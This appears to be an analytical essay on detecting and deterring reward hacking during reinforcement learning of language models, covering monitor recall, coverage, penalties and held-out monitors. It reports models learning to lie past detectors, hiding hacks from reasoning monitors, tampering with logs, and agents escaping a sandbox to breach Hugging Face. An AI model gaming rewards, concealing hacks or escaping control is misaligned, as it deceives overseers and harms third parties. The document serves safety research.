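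They checked this with a second reward model, which learned from the exact rewards instead of from the reviewers' noisy choices. It correctly identified about 70 per cent of undetected lies when the detector's recall was around 60 per cent, 55 per cent when recall was 70 per cent, and almost none when recall was close to 100 per cent. If an ignorant reward model keeps the language model honest, this better-informed one should allow more lying, and it did. Training switched from mostly lies to mostly honest answers at a recall of about 75 per cent with the better-informed reward model and about 60 per cent with the ordinary one. (The second figure comes from an appendix and is lower than the 70 to 75 per cent in the main text, so the position of the switch is only approximate.)

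Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. As the detector's recall fell from 88 to 70 per cent, the share of undetected lies that the better-informed reward model identified rose only modestly, from 35 to 55 per cent, but lying rose from about 25 to about 90 per cent. The KL formula suggests that the two changes may be compatible. Moving from 25 to 90 per cent multiplies the odds of lying by 27. With β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's usual setting, this requires a rise of 0.33 in the payoff gap, which is small relative to the experiment's reward range of −1 to +2.

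Differences in exploration probably explain why DPO produced so much less lying from the same labels. Under GRPO, the model gets direct feedback on which of its own lies earn reward. DPO gives it one fixed lie and one fixed truth for each question, which makes it hard to learn what separates the successful lies from the others. But training on a model's own answers usually produces better performance. DPO also learns only from answers already collected, which makes it a poor substitute for reinforcement learning on tasks where the developer wants the model to find new solutions.

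Given these explanations, 90 or 95 per cent recall may not be safe elsewhere. Cundy and Gleave expect more capable reward models to learn from fewer undetected lies, which would raise the recall needed. Detectors may improve too. Cundy and Gleave's detector scored 0.981 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.995 with a 70-billion-parameter model, where 1 is perfect. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, by contrast, the monitor's verdict changed the reward directly, so there was no poorly informed reward model to limit the effect of the monitor's mistakes on training.

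Honest work also succeeded more easily in the lie-detector experiment than it would in most training runs. The true answer was in the notes and always earned +1, so the honest success rate was effectively 100 per cent. A model that fails 60 per cent of its honest attempts gives up much less by hacking.

Cundy and Gleave also ran a cheaper version of the experiment, without reviewers, in which every flagged answer got a reward of −1, even if it was true. Models trained with a recall of 80 to 90 per cent were still mostly honest, but lying increased again above 90 per cent, where false positives became common. Average rewards don't explain this increase. At a recall of 95 per cent, even with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, a true answer would get 0.8 on average and a lie −0.85. The researchers suggest that the false positives gave the reward model extra information about the detector.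 They describe these results as preliminary, and one unusually deceptive model contributed to the increase.

### Displacement and concealment in the same run

A penalty can displace some hacking and conceal the rest. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, reports a case of this in a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model had to make the tests in a software project pass, and a second language model monitored its reasoning for signs of cheating. In one set of runs, training lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged cheating.

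The researchers measured the shares of answers that were good solutions without cheating, cheating that the monitor caught, and cheating that it missed. Compared with a model trained without the penalty, the penalised model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less overall. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained, so anyone looking only at the flags would have concluded that cheating had nearly stopped.

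The mixture may arise because honest success rates differ between tasks. In the three-option model, with a penalty of 1 and the other numbers from the first example, honest work earns more reward on average than the hidden hack when its success rate is above 75 per cent, and less when it is below. Before the penalty, hacking earned more on every task with an honest success rate below 100 per cent. Training with the penalty could therefore replace hacks with honest solutions on easier tasks and with hidden hacks on harder ones. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not break its results down by difficulty.

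The monitor in those runs read only the model's reasoning, not the resulting code. The researchers did this to isolate the effect of penalising reasoning, and a monitor that also saw the code might have missed fewer hacks. They still recommend against strong penalties on a model's reasoning, because developers may lose a good way of detecting hacks in return for a small gain in performance.

Repairing the flaws worked better. In a separate run that used the monitor only for observation, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. Each time, staff noticed the hack and fixed the bugs behind it, which removed the reward for the hack and the incentive to conceal it. The hacking rate then fell sharply.

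### Punishment that comes with a signal

Animals and people also learn when punishment applies. If one signal is present when a response is punished and another when it is not, the response can become rare under the first signal and stay common under the second. Clinicians sometimes set up such signals to limit a harmless habit to suitable times and places.

Surroundings can act as a signal even when nobody intends them to. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reviews experiments in which animals learned to work for food or drugs in one setting and then received shocks for the same behaviour in another. When the animals went back to the original setting, they resumed the behaviour, so punishment had suppressed it in one place without removing it.

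A model could conceal hacking in this way even if the monitor caught every kind of hack equally well. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 inspects half of all episodes, with R = 1 and s = 0.4. If the model cannot tell which episodes the monitor will inspect, honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking once the penalty exceeds 1.6. If it can tell, a hack in the uninspected half receives the full reward, however large the penalty. The break-even formula therefore applies only when the model cannot predict which episodes the monitor will inspect. The same problem arises after training if a model can tell that the monitor is no longer in use.

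Research on children gives some evidence that punishment can encourage concealment. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds from one West African neighbourhood who attended either a harshly punitive school or one that was not. According to University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), the children from the punitive school were more inclined to lie to hide misbehaviour and lied more convincingly.

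This was a natural experiment, so the researchers didn't assign the children to schools, and families who chose the punitive school may have differed in other ways. The result fits the prediction that a heavier penalty raises the value of hiding, but children also learn from fear, imitation and the approval of adults, none of which has a counterpart in GRPO.

In a later study by Talwar's group, an adult told each child not to look at a toy, left the child alone with it for a minute, then asked whether the child had looked. About two-thirds had. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work* (2014) reports that children were more likely to tell the truth to please an adult or because they thought it was right. Without the hidden camera that filmed the room, the researchers could not have distinguished children who looked and denied it from those who had not looked.

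### Telling the two apart

A developer needs an equivalent of that camera to tell displacement from concealment. The monitor in the earlier example flags 80 per cent of open hacks, 20 per cent of hidden ones and 5 per cent of honest attempts. We can add a second monitor that flags 70, 50 and 5 per cent, respectively. Honest attempts solve 40 per cent of the problems, and hacks solve none.

| What the model does | Flags from the training monitor | Flags from the second monitor | Problems really solved |
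|---|---|---|---|
| Only open hacks | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Only hidden hacks | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| One open hack for every four honest attempts | 20% | 18% | 32% |
| Only honest attempts | 5% | 5% | 40% |

A fall in the training monitor's flags from 80 to 20 per cent could mean that honest work has replaced most of the hacks, or it could mean that every answer is still a hack. The other two columns distinguish between these cases.

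The most direct check is to measure hacking without relying on a monitor. Where the true result is available, as in the coding environment, the share of answers that pass the flawed scorer but fail the real tests shows how often hacking is still rewarded. In other settings, a developer may need people to examine a random sample of answers. The sample has to include answers the monitor did not flag, because concealed hacks are among them.

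A held-out monitor is one whose verdicts never affect the reward, like the second monitor in the table. Cundy and Gleave recommend using one to check whether a model has adapted to the monitor used in training. Its known error rates also give an estimate of hacking:

share of hacks = (flag rate − u) / (t − u)

When every answer is a hidden hack, the training monitor's original rates (t = 0.8 and u = 0.05) give an estimated hacking rate of 20 per cent. The held-out monitor, whose recall was 0.7 on open hacks, gives 69 per cent. Both estimates are below the true rate of 100 per cent, but the gap between them is a warning sign of concealment.

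Agreement between two monitors is weaker evidence, because both may miss the same hacks, as several of Wong and colleagues' judges did. A held-out monitor is more useful if it works differently from the one used in training. It becomes less independent if the developer uses its results to choose which runs to keep, because this favours models whose hacks it misses.

Looking at the monitor's scores can reveal more than counting flags. With the 57 per cent detector in the lie-detector experiment, most of the deceptive model's answers scored too low to trigger a flag, but many scored well above the true answers in the original data. Cundy and Gleave point out that a lower threshold would still have caught them, though with more false alarms. This check works less well for a mostly honest model. Their DPO model's answers also had raised scores, although 85 per cent were true.

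The developer can also fix the flaw in the scorer and measure how many problems the trained model solves. The pass rate should stay about the same if hacking was displaced, because the model was already solving the problems. It should drop if hacking was concealed, because many of the earlier passes came from hacks that no longer work. The prompts should stay the same as in training, since a model that can tell the flaw is gone might switch to honest work for the test and hack again later.

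This test also detects a third outcome, in which hacking stops but the model no longer solves anything, as in Wong and colleagues' degenerate runs. The model's pass rate would then be lower than the untrained model's. But a high pass rate doesn't rule out hacking, because some models solve a problem and overwrite its tests in the same answer. Such an answer passes both before and after the repair, so the developer has to count attempts to use the exploit as well as wrong answers that earn the reward.

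## How much monitoring a training run would need

A developer can use the break-even condition to plan how much monitoring a training run needs. The developer estimates the honest success rate for each group of similar tasks, measures the monitor's recall and false-positive rate on the model's current answers, and calculates the coverage at which honest work earns more reward than hacking. The calculation has to use the monitor's recall on the hack it catches least often, because training favours that hack.

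### Counting inspections

Wong and colleagues' coding runs lasted 400 steps of 256 answers each, or 102,400 episodes. If honest work succeeds 35 per cent of the time, the penalty equals the reward and J is 0.8, honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking only when the monitor inspects more than 0.65/0.8, or about 81 per cent, of episodes. That is more than 83,200 episodes per run. At the starting success rate of 20 per cent, inspecting every episode would only make the two expected rewards equal.

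The developer could lower coverage as the model improves, but this saves few inspections. If the success rate rises steadily from 20 to 35 per cent over the first 100 steps and then stays there, the run would need about 85,600 inspections, 16 per cent fewer than full coverage, and honest work would never earn more than hacking by a useful margin.

Errors in the estimates can greatly change the coverage needed. With 400 honest attempts, scored with the real tests so that hacks don't count as successes, a measured success rate of 35 per cent is accurate to within about 5 points either way. If the true rate could be between 30 and 40 per cent, and J between 0.7 and 0.9, the coverage needed could be between 67 and 100 per cent. A cautious developer would therefore inspect everything.

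### Tasks the model can't yet do

An average success rate can hide tasks on which even full monitoring coverage is not enough. Suppose a run has three equally sized groups of tasks whose success rates average 35 per cent, and the monitor has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1.

| Honest success rate | Coverage needed when P = R |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 35% | 81% |
| 10% | 113% (impossible) |

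A larger penalty doesn't fix the incentives in the hardest group. For hacking to earn no more than honest work there, the average penalty on an inspected and flagged answer, cP, has to reach 1.125R. False positives would then take an average of 0.1125R from an honest attempt, which earns only 0.1R before penalties, so the model would do better by attempting nothing.

For any monitor, a penalty can make honest work the best-paid choice only if

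s > u/t

The limit follows from the break-even condition and the requirement that honest work earn more than an empty answer, which earns nothing but is not flagged by the monitor. It is 5 per cent for the Qwen3 235B judge, 19 per cent for the coding probe at its middle threshold and 45 per cent at its loose one. Tasks below the limit are better left out until the model improves.

An incident in July 2026 suggests how much such tasks matter. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a security evaluation called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved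 one. The agents were not earning rewards during the evaluation. Unsolved tasks may also have kept them working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board.

A developer can also reward the model for stopping. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping on an impossible task earns a reward of e, it beats hacking once the average penalty on a hack exceeds R − e. A reward of 0.3R would lower the average penalty needed from R to 0.7R. The grader has to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, or the model could collect the reward by stopping on tasks it could have solved.

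### The hack that the monitor catches least often

The monitor in the worked case might catch 95 per cent of one kind of hack and 70 per cent of another. If the first kind is four times as common, average recall is 90 per cent. With a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, J is again 0.8, so the developer would set coverage just above 81 per cent. At that level, the second kind of hack would still earn 0.43R on average, more than the 0.27R from an honest attempt.

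With the second hack's own recall, J is 0.6 and the required coverage is 108 per cent, so the developer would have to inspect every episode and also raise the penalty to at least 1.08R. If the monitor catches a hack no more often than it flags honest work, only a different monitor or a repaired scorer will help.

### Measuring recall while the model changes

The false-positive rate is easy to measure. Before hacking begins, almost every flag falls on an honest answer, so the flag rate is approximately the false-positive rate. Wong and colleagues suggest using the first 15 to 20 steps for this. Twenty steps of 256 answers would be enough to measure a 10 per cent rate to within about 1 percentage point.

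Recall is harder to measure because the developer needs examples of hacks, and an estimate made before training soon goes out of date as the model's hacks and internal activations change. Wong and colleagues measured the change in activations by using a probe to score the same answers on activations from the trained and untrained models. For the probe trained on hacks from three of their own runs, the scores did not shift when they repeated those runs. In the seven runs with new seeds, the scores fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 even though hacking stayed low, so a low rate of hacking doesn't show that the monitor still works.

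One way to re-measure recall is to plant known hacks among the answers and count how many the monitor flags. If recall were 95 per cent or lower, the chance of catching 59 hacks out of 59 would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. Catching all 59 therefore supports a recall above 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Other targets need other numbers:

| Recall to be supported | Hacks needed if all are caught | Hacks needed if one is missed |
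|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 11 | 18 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

In the worked example, with full coverage and a penalty equal to the reward, honest work earns more reward on average than hacking once recall exceeds 75 per cent. Testing the monitor on eleven known hacks could be enough to show that recall is above this level if it catches them all, because a monitor with 75 per cent recall would do so only about 4 per cent of the time.

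This reasoning assumes that the planted hacks are a random sample of the hacks the model will use. Testing a monitor on 59 versions of an empty test function gives almost no evidence about whether it would catch a function that prints results without checking them. It gives only weak evidence even about empty functions, because a monitor with repeatable errors will treat near-copies alike. Each kind of hack needs its own varied test set, and nobody can build one for a kind they haven't thought of. The detection rate can be much lower for hacks that emerge in training than for known ones. For the biography probe, it was less than half as high.

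Planting hacks also works differently for probes and judges. Running saved hacks through the current model shows whether its activations have changed too much for a probe to recognise them. A judge that reads only the text, at a temperature of zero, should give a saved hack the same score every time, so repeating the test adds no information. To test the judge on new hacks, the developer can tell the current model to exploit the scorer and use those answers, though a model may hack differently when asked to.

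Expert review of a random sample can find hacks that nobody planted, but it is imprecise while hacks are rare. Suppose the monitor flags 300 of the 2,560 answers from ten steps, and experts find that 60 of them are hacks. They also read a random 300 of the 2,260 unflagged answers and find three more. This suggests about 23 missed hacks, a recall of 73 per cent and a J of 0.63, just below the 0.65 needed for honest work to earn more reward than hacking at full coverage. But three hacks in 300 is consistent with a recall anywhere from 48 to 93 per cent, so the developer still wouldn't know which earns more. Experts could narrow the range by reading only unflagged answers that passed the scorer, because a hack that fails earns no reward and does little harm.

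A held-out monitor gives a third estimate of the training monitor's recall. If the held-out monitor catches 50 confirmed hacks and the training monitor also caught 45 of them, the training monitor's recall is estimated at 90 per cent. This estimate is right only if the two monitors miss hacks independently. If they share weaknesses, as Wong and colleagues' judges do, it is too high.

The developer also has to repeat these checks often. In one of the earlier coding runs, hacks rose from a handful to a fifth of all answers in about 50 steps, so a developer who checked every 100 steps could miss the whole change.

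### Inspecting everything cheaply or a sample thoroughly

In the break-even formula, inspecting every episode with the coding probe (J = 0.41) has the same effect as inspecting a random half with the Kimi K2.5 judge (J = 0.82). The judge would wrongly penalise fewer honest attempts, flagging about 2 per cent of them compared with nearly 10 per cent for the probe. Because the selection is random, the model also cannot tell which answers will not be inspected, though the judge may still have blind spots.

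Combining the probe and the judge works better than using either alone. The probe could check every answer at its loose threshold, and the judge could then read only the answers the probe flags. If their errors are independent, this catches 77 per cent of hacks and flags 2 per cent of honest attempts, giving a J of 0.75. While hacks are rare, the judge reads about 40 per cent of answers. If it read a random 40 per cent without the probe, J would be only 0.33.

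A hack that the probe never flags never reaches the judge. If the judge also received a random tenth of the unflagged answers, it would catch about 9 per cent of such hacks. At a success rate of 35 per cent, the penalty would then have to be about ten times the reward for honest work to earn more than these hacks. GRPO's normalisation weakens penalties of that size, so the random sample is more useful for discovering the hack than for deterring it.

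### Penalties, screening and loose thresholds

Screening has no break-even coverage, but it damages the monitor less than a penalty. When Wong and colleagues used probes to screen answers, they found no shift in the model's activations that lowered the probes' scores. Under penalties, the shift tended to be larger when the monitor had more influence on the reward, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.24). They therefore recommend using probes for screening, although screening did not always prevent hacking.

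They also recommend a threshold that catches most hacks but produces many false positives. Whether this is wise depends on whether flagged attempts are penalised or screened out. Under a penalty, moving the coding probe from its middle to its loose threshold raises J only from 0.41 to 0.48, but it raises the lowest workable success rate from 19 to 45 per cent. Under screening, a false positive removes an honest attempt from training without penalising it. With a false-positive rate near 50 per cent, though, a group of sixteen honest answers shrinks to about eight, and more groups end up with identical rewards, which provide no training signal.

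### Better monitors for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues tested their recommendations in their other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and either screened with a probe or penalised with a more robust judge. The table compares the results with those from training without a monitor.

| Environment | Monitor | Change in hacking, percentage points |
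|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | −22.4 |
| Medical advice | Judge | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | −86.2 |

In the medical environment, both monitors reduced hacking to the level seen without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe but did not fall with the judge. The new threshold raised the probe's recall to 75 per cent and its false-positive rate to 48 per cent, so J rose from 0.08 to 0.27. The monitors account for only part of the drop in hacking, because honest answers to the easier questions were already rewarded slightly more than agreement.

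In the biography environment, the scorer extracts checkable claims from a paragraph and compares them with Wikipedia. The detail score rises with the number of claims, up to 15, and the correctness score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The loophole was that the reward counted detail twice.

| Training | Detail | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 |
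| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Without a monitor, the model made about 14 claims per paragraph, and Wikipedia supported roughly one in nine. The improved probe hardly changed either figure. Lowering its threshold had raised recall from 62 to 68 per cent, but also false positives from 27 to 32 per cent, so J barely changed, at about 0.36. Screening and the easier subjects had each made the probe's results slightly worse.

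The improved judge stopped the hacking, but the model still learned less about accuracy than it did without the loophole. Its correctness score reached 0.32, compared with 0.49 when detail counted only once. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

### Monitors that feed the reward and monitors that only observe

These calculations concern monitors whose flags change the reward. A monitor can also leave the reward alone and alert staff, who then stop the run or fix the scorer. This requires far less coverage, because staff can start work on a hack after seeing it once.

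Suppose a monitor with a recall of 0.5 inspects a random tenth of episodes and so flags 5 per cent of hacks. Penalties based on these flags would be nearly useless, but the monitor would probably still flag at least one of 59 hacks. The chance that it misses them all is 0.95⁵⁹, the same 4.8 per cent as before. If 1 per cent of answers are hacks, the model produces 59 in about 23 steps. With a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, staff would have to read about 58 false alarms in that time to find about three real hacks. The estimate again fails for kinds of hack that the monitor never catches.

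OpenAI's technical report describes a set of monitors that reads models' reasoning and actions during reinforcement learning and alerts staff to cheating, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Separately, what the company calls alignment reward models change the reward to discourage unsafe behaviour.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The proposals listed in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* include tuning graders to penalise attempted hacks and running live monitoring with high recall. The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Training then gives the model less reason to keep signs of hacking out of its reasoning, where the monitors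 look for them.

Some evidence supports keeping monitoring separate from the reward. In its 2025 experiments, OpenAI found that a monitor caught far more hacks when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. In the runs behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found models trying to hide cheating from the automated graders, for example by tampering with their outputs or message logs. The same models described these attempts openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI saw little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. This behaviour is expected if only the graders affect the reward, although OpenAI could count only the attempts its reviews detected.

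Even when a monitor only observes, staff who use it to decide which runs to continue can unintentionally favour hacks that it misses. This effect should be weaker than that of penalising each answer, because staff make few such decisions.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system much like the combination of probe and judge. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive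 an alert about a serious breach and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This suggests that a large developer can afford to inspect every episode, at least with a cheap first stage. But neither that post nor OpenAI's later one on the incident gives the recall, the false-positive rate or the share of episodes that reach the investigators. The technical report says recall for the behaviours in the incident has improved but gives no figure. Outsiders therefore can't work out from these documents whether honest work earns more reward than hacking in OpenAI's training runs.

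OpenAI's published results come mostly from replaying known cases. In July 2026, OpenAI tested a monitor for long-running models on a small set of past sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident.

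The replay is encouraging but gives little information about recall. Catching one incident out of one supports only a recall above 5 per cent, by the same rule that requires 59 hacks to support a recall above 95 per cent. OpenAI had also used the incident to improve its monitoring, so the replay was not an independent test. A case from September is better evidence because nobody had planted it. Business Today reports that a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes.

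Reports of caught hacks don't show recall, the share of all hacks that are caught, either. For example, Wong and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview as a source on models that cheated at machine-learning tasks by using the test data. To calculate recall from such cases, a developer also needs an estimate of how many hacks nobody caught.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If OpenAI published such results separately for each kind of hack, along with false-positive rates, they would be close to the data needed for the coverage calculation.

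### Repairing the flaw instead

A developer who fixes the scorer doesn't need to penalise hacking. Once the exploit stops working, a hack gets no reward, so honest work gets more reward on average on any task where it sometimes succeeds, regardless of the monitor, its coverage or the penalty. In the biography results, counting each detail only once led to much more accurate writing than the best monitor did. Wong and colleagues say that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the environment, and OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed.

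A developer can repair only the flaws it knows about. OpenAI says that the scale of its training, unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task is solvable as intended. Some flaws also have no simple fix. The medical environment imitates a judge that is biased towards answers that please the patient, and removing a bias like that from a real judge is a research problem. In other cases it isn't clear that there is a flaw, since developers often want a model to find shortcuts.

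A repair also doesn't undo what the model has already learned. OpenAI found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. It thinks rewarding this behaviour in training may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the evaluation.

A late repair may also fail if every answer in a group uses the exploit and none contains a correct solution. The repair then changes every reward from R to zero, but the rewards are still identical, so they give GRPO no learning signal. The developer would have to return to a version of the model saved before the exploit took over, which is possible only if a monitor or a reviewer can show when that happened.
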